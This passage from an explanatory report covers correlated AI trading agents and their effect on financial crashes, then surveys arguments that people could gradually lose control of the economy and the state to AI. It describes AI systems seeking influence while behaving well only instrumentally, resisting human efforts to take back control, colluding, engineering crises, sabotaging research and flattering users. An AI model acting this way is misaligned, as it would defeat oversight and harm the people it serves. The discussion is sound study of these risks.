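Here h is the share of the variation that comes from the client, c is the share of the rest that is common to all models, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same company's model. Kohli took c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. H = 0.66 comes from worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one company had 80.5% of it. With h = 0.4, the correlation r is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or 0.49. By the earlier formula, millions of such agents are equivalent to about two independent investors. If use were spread evenly over a vast number of models, the figure would rise only to 3.5, because the agents would still share the variation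 common to all models.

The figure of two is uncertain. Kohli assumed the value of h rather than measuring it, and raising h to 0.8 gives about six independent investors. Chatbot use is also a rough proxy for the models that financial firms choose. Spending by companies that build on AI models is less concentrated and gives a figure of 2.7.

Kohli measured simultaneous selling by how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down over five days, using the fall exceeded in only one five-day period in a hundred. That fall was 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Older automated advisers, given the same opinions but set to review each client monthly on a different day, caused much smaller falls. At a 5% share, the agents' fall was 1.8 times as large as the older advisers', though with a wide margin of error. Everyday volatility hardly changed, so a regulator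 who watched only volatility would miss the danger.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, when these shares fell about 40%, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower crisis of 2008, they made the lowest point slightly higher because they sold early and started buying again before prices hit bottom.

Kohli then changed one feature at a time and measured the effect on the worst-case fall:

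| Change | Effect on the worst-case fall (95% margin) |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular models | 0% (± 5) |
| Opinions tailored more closely to each client | +6% (± 3) |
| Heavy random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% (± 4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| A cap on the agents' trading once their combined volume is high | −35% (± 4) |
| Different settings for each agent's selling rules | −52% (± 6) |
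| Slower trades, the cap and different settings together | −63% (± 4) |

Using more models made no difference because agents acting on their opinions mostly move money between shares. An agent that comes to prefer one share to another buys the first and sells the second, which leaves the overall market about where it was. When volatility rises, agents with a volatility target sell both shares, whichever model they run on. Most of this selling was a response to the same bad day rather than to other agents' sales, so fire-sale spirals played only a small part. That explains why, against volatility targets, giving each agent a different target helped much more (−65%) than slower trading (−19%). Slower trading worked better against drawdown rules, which make agents sell a large amount at once.

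The number of models did matter when one of them failed. Kohli fed five days of false pessimism to the model that 80% of agents used, and the market fell by about 1%. The same error in one of ten equally popular models lowered the market by 0.2%. When the error reached every model, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, however many models there were. Using varied models therefore protects against one supplier's faulty update, but not against a false report that reaches every model.

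The main finding depends on the assumption that agents mostly have opinions about which shares are better, and seldom turn against shares in general. Real language models might behave differently. Kohli cites evidence that their forecasts project recent returns into the future about three times as strongly as people's do, which could lead them all to forecast poor returns after a bad month. Agents with similar models would then sell together even without a selling rule, and the number of models would matter more. Kohli's agents are also formulas rather than language models, and the simulation has no bargain hunters who might buy what the agents sell, or speculators who might sell ahead of them. The claim that selling rules are dangerous has better support, since such rules drove much of the selling in 1987 without any AI. Tests with real language models are still needed to establish whether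 the number of models hardly matters.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory experiments on investment decisions, replacing the human participants with language models to test whether the models herd as people do. The models made more rational decisions than the people had and relied mostly on their own private information instead of the market trend. Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

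They also got the models to herd when herding was the best strategy, by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. Owners of trading agents will usually give that instruction, so the result is less reassuring about real markets than about laboratory settings. Liu, in a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, noted that AI could in theory either reduce or increase herding, because a program may lack human biases or may reproduce them.

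Agents that resist the crowd can still act alike. In a laboratory, each participant receives a different private clue, so those who trust their own clue act differently. In a market, thousands of agents may read the same company report. If they run on the same model, they will probably interpret it in the same way and could all sell without copying one another. The experiments with people measured imitation, whereas r in the formula measures similarity from any cause.

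*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check on Hansen and Lee by studying bank runs, a different kind of crowd behaviour. A bank lends out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw does best to withdraw first. In simulations, Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to runs. Language models were less prone to them, and their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

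This agrees with Hansen and Lee that language models do not simply herd. It is also compatible with Ross and colleagues' finding that models act alike, because a correlation of one half leaves plenty of room for them to act differently. The contrast with Q-learning suggests that the kind of AI a firm uses matters as much as how many firms use it.

### What officials have seen and what they expect

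In a speech on 16 November, *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways. He also warned that agents could speed up bank runs. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr thinks agents might detect a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond.

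Those are forecasts. Barr reported that major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the banks could verify, which is a problem of identity and consent rather than a bank run. He added that few traders yet use generative AI to trade autonomously.

The danger of automatic transfers would depend on how correlated the agents' decisions are. Suppose 10,000 customers of a bank use agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of moving its customer's savings on a given day. If the agents decide independently, about 100 customers leave each day, and almost never more than 140. If all the agents respond to the same trigger, all 10,000 customers leave together on one day in 100, on average, and nobody leaves on the other days. The daily average is the same, but the bank can keep enough cash only in the first case.

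Technical hurdles and customers' inertia make a bank run by AI agents unlikely soon, according to *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026). But inertia is a weaker protection than it sounds, because an agent that a customer has authorised once doesn't share it.

In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026) gave a similar account for the Bank of England in June. Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden warned that this could change quickly and that agents responding to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. But Breeden's most immediate worry was cyberattacks.

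The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from many countries, began a similarly general consultation on 10 June about sound practices for adopting AI, as Breeden noted. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that 87% of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey, published days before Barr's speech, named AI as an important risk to the financial system. But the concerns it listed were cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and the chance that disappointing AI profits would bring down share prices, so the 87% figure does not measure how many experts expect agents to herd.

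*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a reason why agents can be alike and still do little harm today. In its model, AI multiplies risk by 1/(1 − x), where x is proportional to the product of how widely firms adopt AI, how alike the systems are, and how strongly their actions feed back into the data they learn from. If x is 0.8, risk is five times as high. Halving adoption alone lowers x to 0.4 and the multiplier to about 1.7. Risk would therefore rise faster and faster as adoption grew, so a few quiet years with few trading agents would be weak evidence of how a market full of them would behave.

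### Markets that people cannot read

Regulators might see every trade that agents make and still not know why the agents made them. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, raised this problem with central bankers in August at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, as when the seller of a used car knows about a fault and the buyer doesn't. The buyer still knows what a fault is and can send a mechanic to look for one. Brunnermeier is concerned about "asymmetric understanding", in which agents learn how people think and respond, but people cannot translate an agent's way of deciding into ideas they know, even with more information.

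People would then learn less from prices. When the price of wheat rises, a baker can guess that traders expect a poor harvest, because the baker knows roughly why traders buy wheat. If most buyers are agents whose reasons are unknown, the rise might reflect an expected poor harvest, a bet on what other agents will do, or collusion that the agents have learned. Brunnermeier adds in his slides that arbitrage would do less to steady the market. An investor who would normally buy a share that looks cheap may hesitate if nobody can tell how the agents will move its price tomorrow.

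Central banks have a particular problem because they work through markets. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate and relies on traders to transmit its policy to mortgages and company loans. Traders try to predict its decisions while it tries to predict their response. Brunnermeier expects agents to become better at this than the central bank. In a passage quoted by the Reuters reporter Ann Saphir, he describes a game with central banks in which "the market understands them better than they understand it". Agents might even engineer a crisis that forces the central bank to rescue them, and profit from the rescue.

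The remedies mostly reverse what central banks and regulators have done in recent decades. Brunnermeier would divide markets into segments, so that people have somewhere to trade if the agents' markets fail. Rules would be simple and blunt, designed to work tolerably in the worst case instead of very well in the expected one. Central banks would reveal less about their plans and act directly, for example by intervening in credit markets, instead of relying on traders. Authorities would try to influence the goals that developers train into AI models. They would also test how banks cope when an AI supplier fails, and make it cheaper to switch suppliers. Brunnermeier's example of dependence on a supplier is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026.

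A central bank can't keep agents guessing just by saying less, because they could work out a hidden rule from its past decisions. Brunnermeier argues that only real randomness would keep its decisions unpredictable. Suppose agents gain 10 from an engineered crisis if the central bank rescues them and lose 10 if it doesn't. If they discover that it always steps in when two large banks are in trouble, they can arrange for that to happen. If it rescues them at random 40% of the time, they lose 2 on average and have no reason to try. The weakness of this plan is that a central bank facing a real crisis will want to step in regardless of the random draw. In his slides, Brunnermeier makes the same point about promises never to bail anyone out, and mentions the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

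Brunnermeier describes the policy ideas as speculative, concentrates on an extreme scenario, and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh its dangers. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, the Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan questioned whether the problem is new. He argued that people are also hard to explain and often pursue the wrong goals, that lenders already demand collateral from opaque borrowers, and that people will have AI on their side too. Rajan suggested that the greatest danger may instead be agents that act alike, as portfolio insurers did in 1987.

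To see how likely that is, Rajan asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly, and got three clearly different verses. The test is weak evidence about financial agents, because a nursery rhyme can be rewritten well in countless ways, while an agent holding a falling share can only buy, sell or wait.

The two dangers also partly exclude each other. If most agents run on a few models that anyone can use, a central bank can give those models the same news the agents receive and see how they respond. It would not know the agents' private instructions, but it would know much more than in Brunnermeier's scenario. Agents are hardest to predict when each firm trains its own in secret, but such agents are also the least likely to share a fault. Policymakers may therefore have to accept more of one danger to reduce the other. Rajan warned that some of Brunnermeier's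 measures would spread the ownership of AI more widely while making the systems more alike. An authority that shaped how every developer trains its models could have that effect, and any mistake in its guidance would then affect all those models.

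## How could people lose control of the economy without any single failure?

People could lose control of an economy even if it never has the kind of financial crisis that concerned Brunnermeier and Rajan. In gradual disempowerment, AI agents do what firms ask, profits rise and shops are well stocked, yet people have less and less say over what the economy produces.

### Three earlier accounts

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can quickly learn which tactics reduce reported crimes, but learning which ones prevent crime is much harder, because discouraging complaints also reduces reports. Machine learning widens this gap by trying far more strategies than people can. Christiano expected companies, police forces and legislatures to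 keep getting better at hitting their targets while the targets drifted away from what people had wanted. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would only persuade them that they had made a difference. People really would be getting richer for a while, so there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

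Christiano also described how people could lose control suddenly. Some AI systems might seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while doing so helped them gain it. A war or cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures among automated systems that people could no longer do without. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that once people had delegated the work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they could not simply take it back, because they would have nobody else to do it and the AI workers could stop them from trying.

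Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which people lose control of the economy but no particular company or AI system is to blame. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies start to trade mainly with one another in materials, construction and robots, until this "production web" can run without anyone outside it. Its goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm. Eventually the web uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

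Critch told the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks fall behind or automate themselves. Each version ends the same way because competition pushes every company in the same direction. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going no matter who is in front, even if one person wanders off. Shutting down one company would achieve little because another would take its place.

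Critch's story is weakest where it links automation to harm. Competition explains why companies automate, but not why they would stop serving their owners. A company whose AI obeyed its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with the same partners and produce just as cheaply, while still using its profits as the shareholders wished. The companies in the story stop serving their owners because their software learned its real goals from whatever had once made a business productive, and nobody can tell what those goals are.

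The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals attack power grids through household devices. Researchers usually treat such harms as separate from threats to human survival, but Kasirzadeh showed how they could add up to one. An accumulative catastrophe still ends in a collapse, so it depends on failures spreading from one part of society to another.

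### Six claims

In the best-known version of the argument, nothing has to collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set it out in six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures today broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
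3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can lead to losses in the others.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they will end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, and perhaps unable to survive.

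The Effective Altruism Forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the first claim. If today's institutions serve people worse than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, the feedback that should correct them may already be weak. Kulveit and colleagues allow for much of this, since they claim only that the systems satisfy people to some degree and could get much worse. The criticism matters more for remedies, because protecting the influence people have now would not help those who already have little.

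The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which in turn depends on the distinction in the second. People steer an economy explicitly when they boycott a company, go on strike, refuse to work in an industry they dislike or pay extra for goods that match their values. They also steer it implicitly, without trying. Coffee is on sale in a rich country because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and none of them has to care about the person who drinks it. That person can pay for the coffee because some other employer needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so most production follows what people choose to buy.

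Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it. Explicit influence depends on it. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the boycotters have money to withhold.

### Why firms would hand over work and decisions

Competition can force firms to give up human control even if none of them wants to. Suppose the two television shops each pay $400 for a set and spend another $10 per set on staff who check what their agents buy and charge. Competition then keeps the price at about $410. A shop that stops checking can charge $409, take every customer and earn $9 a set. Its rival has to stop checking too, and the price falls to about $400. Neither shop ends up better off, but customers save $10, so few people have a reason to object.

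The result reverses if unchecked agents' mistakes cost more than $10 a set. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, lost money until it had to check prices before quoting them. The pressure to drop human checks should therefore grow as agents become more reliable.

People will probably compete with other people who use AI before they compete with AI alone. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of how people use language models, points out that people working with AI could win by being faster, even if their work reflected human values less well than work done by people alone. Influence could then shift before anyone lost a job.

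Firms have other reasons to prefer agents. A person needs years of training, whereas a firm can copy a trained agent for the cost of the computing power. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI.

Automation can happen sooner because people expect it. Suppose a course costs $40,000 and raises a worker's pay by $5,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the worker needs eight years to recover the cost. A worker who expects agents to take over the job in five years would get back only $25,000, and so will not enrol. If many workers decide this way, firms run short of skilled people and turn to agents sooner.

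Agents may also take over decisions about capital, such as which suppliers to use and which factories to build. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a hypothetical company board that overrules its AI's advice and sees the share price plunge, because the AI had the better strategy. Boards that learn from such cases would keep the formal right to decide but rarely use it.

A common objection is that people have always found new work after machines took their old jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left the rest to people, whereas AI could compete with people in nearly every kind of thinking. A stronger objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than any assistant still hires one, because typing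 takes time away from legal work. People could likewise keep jobs that agents would do better, as long as computing power is scarce. The start of claim 3, that the economy will stop needing human labour, would then be false.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what happens in the long run if computers can do every kind of work, including physical work, and computing power grows without limit. People still earn wages, because their work saves computing power that has other uses. But those savings also put a ceiling on pay. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of a cook's work costs $8, nobody will pay a cook more than $8 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of total income is then at most

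H / (Q + H),

where Q is the computing power available and H is the amount it would take to replicate everyone's work. If the two are equal, labour gets at most half of all income. If Q grows to 99 times H, it gets at most 1%.

People can't escape this by specialising in something essential. If humans alone grew food, for example, the supply of food would stay flat while the output of everything else grew, and food would become so expensive that automating it would be profitable. Only work that the economy can do without, perhaps crafts or hospitality, might continue to be done only by people.

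Comparative advantage could therefore protect jobs and wages but not labour's share of income, which matters more for influence over what the economy produces. Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before. This limit may also be far away. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about as many calculations per second as 1,000 to 100,000 human brains, although an agent may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

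Kulveit (2026), in *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, doubts that economists' usual models apply at all. Five-year-olds, for instance, are not employable in a modern economy, even though comparative advantage suggests there should be work for them, because finding, instructing and supervising a worker can cost an employer more than the work is worth. One reader responded that child actors do find work and that many artists still prefer live models to photographs. Such jobs would survive because they require a human being, but they seem unlikely to support most of the population.

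### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy around them is rich.

Suppose an economy with 100 plots of land grows tenfold while households' share of spending falls from 70% to 10%, and that all buyers spend the same fraction of their budgets on land.

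| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Household spending | 70 | 100 |
| All other spending | 30 | 900 |
| Plots of land that households can afford | 70 | 10 |

Households can buy 43% more than before, but nine tenths of production now meets demand from other buyers, which has grown thirtyfold. A company deciding whether to build flats or a data centre will look mainly at what those other buyers want. This is relative disempowerment, though it would appear as a boom in ordinary economic statistics.

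The land example shows how relative disempowerment could become absolute. When the supply of something is fixed, the amount households get depends on their share of total spending rather than on how much they spend. Households in this example end up with a seventh of the land they used to have. The same could happen with energy or raw materials if supply failed to keep up with demand. Poorer households would suffer first, because the total of 100 may be shared unevenly.

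However, a low household share does not prove that people have lost control. Much of today's non-household spending serves households indirectly, as when a bakery buys an oven. If the 900 pays for machines that will later make things people want, people have lost less control than the fall to 10% suggests. Whether they have lost control depends on who decides how to spend the 900 and for whose benefit.

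The loss of control does not have to be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)*, permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. Dependence on AI does not have to lead to that, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals and the rules.

### Would people still own the capital?

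The strongest economic objection is that the 900 would still belong to people. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepted that people might stop earning wages, but argued that if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners could have capable agents invest for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition among them could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Davidson therefore denies claim 3, because people could lose their jobs and keep their influence.

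Defenders of the argument gave three replies. The first was that it is hard to keep a steady share of a radically changing economy, especially when the law keeps ordinary investors out of many young private companies. Davidson's supporters answered that the same barriers would hold back AI systems at least as much.

Defenders also pointed out that people who live on capital would rely more on the state to protect their property. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. The answer was that someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on capital could be left with nothing.

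The third reply was that legal ownership can outlast real control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although he has almost no say over the money. But the example also counts against the idea that control would be lost quietly, because Parliament's side executed one British monarch after a civil war and another fled during a revolution.

Some of the other spending might come from AI systems themselves. Kulveit argues that economic models assume only people consume, and that if AI systems owned capital and pursued their own goals, their spending should count as consumption too. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead to this, because an owner can let an agent make money unsupervised and still keep the profits. Davidson has the better case here, since firms gain from letting agents make decisions but not from giving them the proceeds.

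Ownership would still protect only people with assets. Davidson expected a small fraction of people to hold most of the capital, and thought extreme concentration of power among them was more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. Workers who own little could experience both outcomes in much the same way.

Governments could spread the income more widely. *How to Count AIs (2026)*, which proposes a new kind of legal entity for AI agents, argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that a state could direct them to people who lose their jobs. In the example, taxing half of the 900 and giving it to households would raise their spending to 550, or 55% of the total. This objection again denies that lost wages mean lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state, because people would come to rely on a government that no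 longer needed their taxes. The objection is economically sound, but it holds only while the state is willing to pay.

### Would obedient agents keep people in charge?

If agents faithfully obey their principals, people need not lose control by handing decisions to them. Davidson went further, arguing that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to agents that are more competent and better motivated than people. Owners who wondered whether they were losing influence could ask their agents and get an honest answer. This argument denies claim 3 in another way, because the economy would still follow human wishes even though it no longer relied on human thought.

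Part of the disagreement is about whom the agents would obey. An agent that works for a company may serve the company's interests over those of anyone in it, including its chief executive. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that even if each person's agent is perfectly loyal, competition between people can leave them all worse off.

Suppose two companies are competing. The owners of the first tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible. The owners of the second give the same instruction but add that people must stay in charge. Defenders of the argument expect the first company to win, after which its owners no longer control it. Critics answer that the second company's AI could seek power in the same way and then let the owners decide how to use that power, giving up almost nothing by doing so.

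The disagreement is about whether human control has a recurring cost. If the second company loses 10% of its value once, while making sure its agents are trustworthy, it stays 10% behind and survives. If it falls another 1% behind every year, it will be half its rival's size after about 70 years. Nobody has measured this cost for capable agents, but it could well recur if every new model needs fresh checks.

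Davidson also doubted that agents would stay slightly disobedient for decades. If they were trustworthy enough to help researchers improve their successors, the problem would shrink. If they sabotaged that work, the danger would be a deliberate AI takeover rather than gradual drift. Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite obedient AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

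Davidson tried to build the strongest case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, around twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models. Many customers prefer agents that flatter them and play down long-term risks. A minority insists on honest agents, but it uses AI less and starts fewer companies, so its share of the economy shrinks. Nobody forces people to give up control, but even obedient agents can fail to protect people who don't ask them to.

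Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out the people who would resist. In their accounts, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and almost nothing counteracts this. Jedlička expects protest movements, fierce disagreement about what AI means and major social conflict, any of which could slow or reverse the trend. This contradicts claim 6, because people who saw their influence shrinking would act before they lost it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. Jedlička is right that they don't estimate how strong resistance would be. But he doesn't show that it would succeed, and workers and consumers would have less bargaining power the longer they waited.

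### What the labour figures show so far

If agents are replacing human labour, workers should receive a smaller share of national income. In the United States, employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total earned in producing the country's output, down from a peak share around 1970.

The fall in labour's share is consistent with the argument but is weak evidence for it, because much of the fall happened long before AI agents existed. The share can also fall while pay rises. If pay grows from $50 to $52 while total income grows from $100 to $105, labour's share drops from 50% to 49.5%. Higher rents, a shift towards industries that employ few people, or growth in self-employment, whose earnings this measure leaves out, could also lower the share. So could AI, without replacing any workers, if chip makers and other suppliers earned large profits from the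 AI boom. Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share of about 60%, but that figure uses a different measure, so the difference between the two figures does not show a decline.

The amount of money agents spend without human approval would be a more direct sign of lost control than labour's share of income, which does not measure control. That amount is probably still very small, since agents make only a tiny share of online purchases, even counting those that people approve.

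### How collusion and cascades bear on the argument

Collusion between pricing agents could speed up disempowerment by moving money from shoppers to the owners of firms. It would also lower labour's share of income without replacing workers, which is another reason not to treat a falling share as proof that workers are being replaced. But collusion could weaken the pressure to remove people from decisions. If the two television shops both charge $600, either can afford to spend $10 a set on human checks and stay in business. The owners would still earn more without the checks, but competition would no longer force them to drop them.

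Cascading failures matter most in the accounts that end in collapse, Christiano's sudden ending and Kasirzadeh's scenario. In the slower version, a crash could help people by showing them how much they depend on agents while they can still change course. Christiano cautioned that a society good at preventing small failures might never get such a warning. A crash could also increase dependence if other agents were the only ones able to respond quickly enough to contain it.

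Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on collusion or a crash. In the example of tenfold growth, households' share of spending could fall from 70% to 10% even if every price were competitive and every firm could pay its debts.

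## Could governments and voters correct a gradual loss of control?

If agents take over most paid work, a government could still tax the automated firms and share out the money. Whether it would keep doing so depends on why governments serve their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments do so in large part because they need their citizens, and that AI could remove that need.

### Taxpayers, workers and soldiers

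States have needed their people's taxes, labour and military service, which has given people bargaining power. Many of the men who fought for Britain in the First World War could not vote, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education, and democracy followed about two generations later.

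Suppose a government raises 100 a year, of which 80 comes from ordinary people and 20 from companies. If half the people refuse to pay, it loses 40 and has to negotiate. Now suppose AI companies grow until they pay 380, while people's taxes fall to 20. The same revolt then costs the government 10 out of 400, a loss it can easily ignore.

Soldiers and officials can also resist a government by refusing orders. During the coup attempt of August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. This check often fails, as it did when troops in Beijing obeyed their orders in 1989, but a ruler can't be sure in advance that it will. A ruler with obedient autonomous weapons would not have that doubt. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government break up protests before they form.

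A government that needs its people may also have more reason to control them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. She argued that they did so to teach obedience.

Votes may also protect people whom the state doesn't need. Retired people do little paid work and armies don't recruit them, yet few elected governments risk cutting their pensions. This is a serious problem for the claim that people's political influence depends on their usefulness to the state. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and the state depends on those workers. The example of pensioners therefore doesn't show that elections would still protect people if the state needed almost nobody.

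### What oil states show

Some governments already fund themselves with money that their people do not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most sell oil. According to the usual theory, a government that collects few taxes faces less public pressure for a say in its spending, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic.

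But oil countries differ from others in many ways, so comparing countries can mislead. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study that followed individual countries over time, some from as far back as the nineteenth century. They found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies and could keep far more of the profit. On that view, oil wealth endangers democracy mainly when the government collects it.

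Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But it is a weak test of the argument about governments' need for their citizens, because Norway still taxes its people heavily, relies on their labor and saves much of the oil money in a fund. Qatar is closer to the case Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. Its citizens make up only about a tenth of the population, pay no income tax on their wages and leave most of the work to foreigners, and although they live well, they have little say in government.

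Dependence on AI could be worse for citizens than dependence on oil, since even an oil state needs people to staff its police and ministries. But AI profits go first to private companies, which could help citizens by resisting a would-be autocrat, or could end up controlling the government themselves. Oil states show that citizens can lose bargaining power but do not always lose it. However, no oil state has had a government that needed neither its people's taxes nor their obedience.

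### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel argument about culture, by which they mean beliefs, customs, art and media. Until now, an idea that badly harmed its followers spread less as a result. Suppose each member of a destructive cult recruits an average of 0.8 new members before leaving or dying, so the cult shrinks. If AI systems repeat its message and bring in another 0.3 recruits per member, the total rises to 1.1 and the cult grows, even though it harms its members as much as before.

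An early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, later models learned from those texts, and a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, and developers usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour, so people still had control over what the models passed on. The cultural argument is also less direct than the one about the state, because an idea that circulates among machines can't change an election until it reaches voters or the systems that advise them.

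### How economic power becomes political power

It is natural to hope that the state will restrain the economy and that public opinion will restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can work in the other direction:

1. Firms that replace their staff with agents earn more than firms that don't.
2. They spend part of the profit on lobbying, political campaigns and advertising.
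3. Legislators relax the rules that hold automation back, such as a requirement that a person approve certain decisions.
4. The firms automate further, earn more and have more to spend on politics, while workers who have lost wages have less.

How far this process goes depends on how much profit each round produces compared with the one before. If an extra $10 million in profit leads to rule changes worth $5 million, which lead to changes worth $2.5 million, and so on, the total approaches $20 million and the process fades. If each round produces at least as much as the one before, only the size of the economy limits the total. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI.

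Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. That campaign eventually failed, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% now. Doctors could count the deaths, and most voters and judges did not depend on tobacco companies for their income. But the people and institutions that should correct problems with AI might rely on AI companies for tax revenue, income and advice.

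Using one part of society to protect another can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, redistribution can make people rely on the state, and a state that regulates AI-written media to protect voters gains power over what they read.

People can reverse a loss of influence as long as they can both force a change and live through it. Suppose agents have run a country's food distribution for thirty years. Training enough people to replace them would take five years, and the shops hold food for two weeks. Voters could still order a switch back, but the country could not make it quickly without going hungry. It would have to keep the agents running during the change, which would require the cooperation of the agents or whoever controls them. Competition between countries makes reversal harder, because a country that returned decisions to slower human officials might fall behind its rivals.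 The loss would become permanent if people could no longer force even a slow, planned reversal, for instance because automated police made resistance hopeless.

### Would people notice, and would AI advice help?

One objection is that people would see a gradual loss of control coming and vote to stop it. Many Americans are already uneasy about how fast AI is developing, so concern can become widespread long before most work is automated. But unease about speed doesn't show that they expect to lose influence over the state.

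AI could make people better informed. 80,000 Hours lists as one reason for optimism that advanced systems, if safe in other respects, will help people deal with these problems. A loyal AI adviser could warn its user that households' share of spending was falling, explain a bill in plain words, or suggest a treaty that rival governments could verify.

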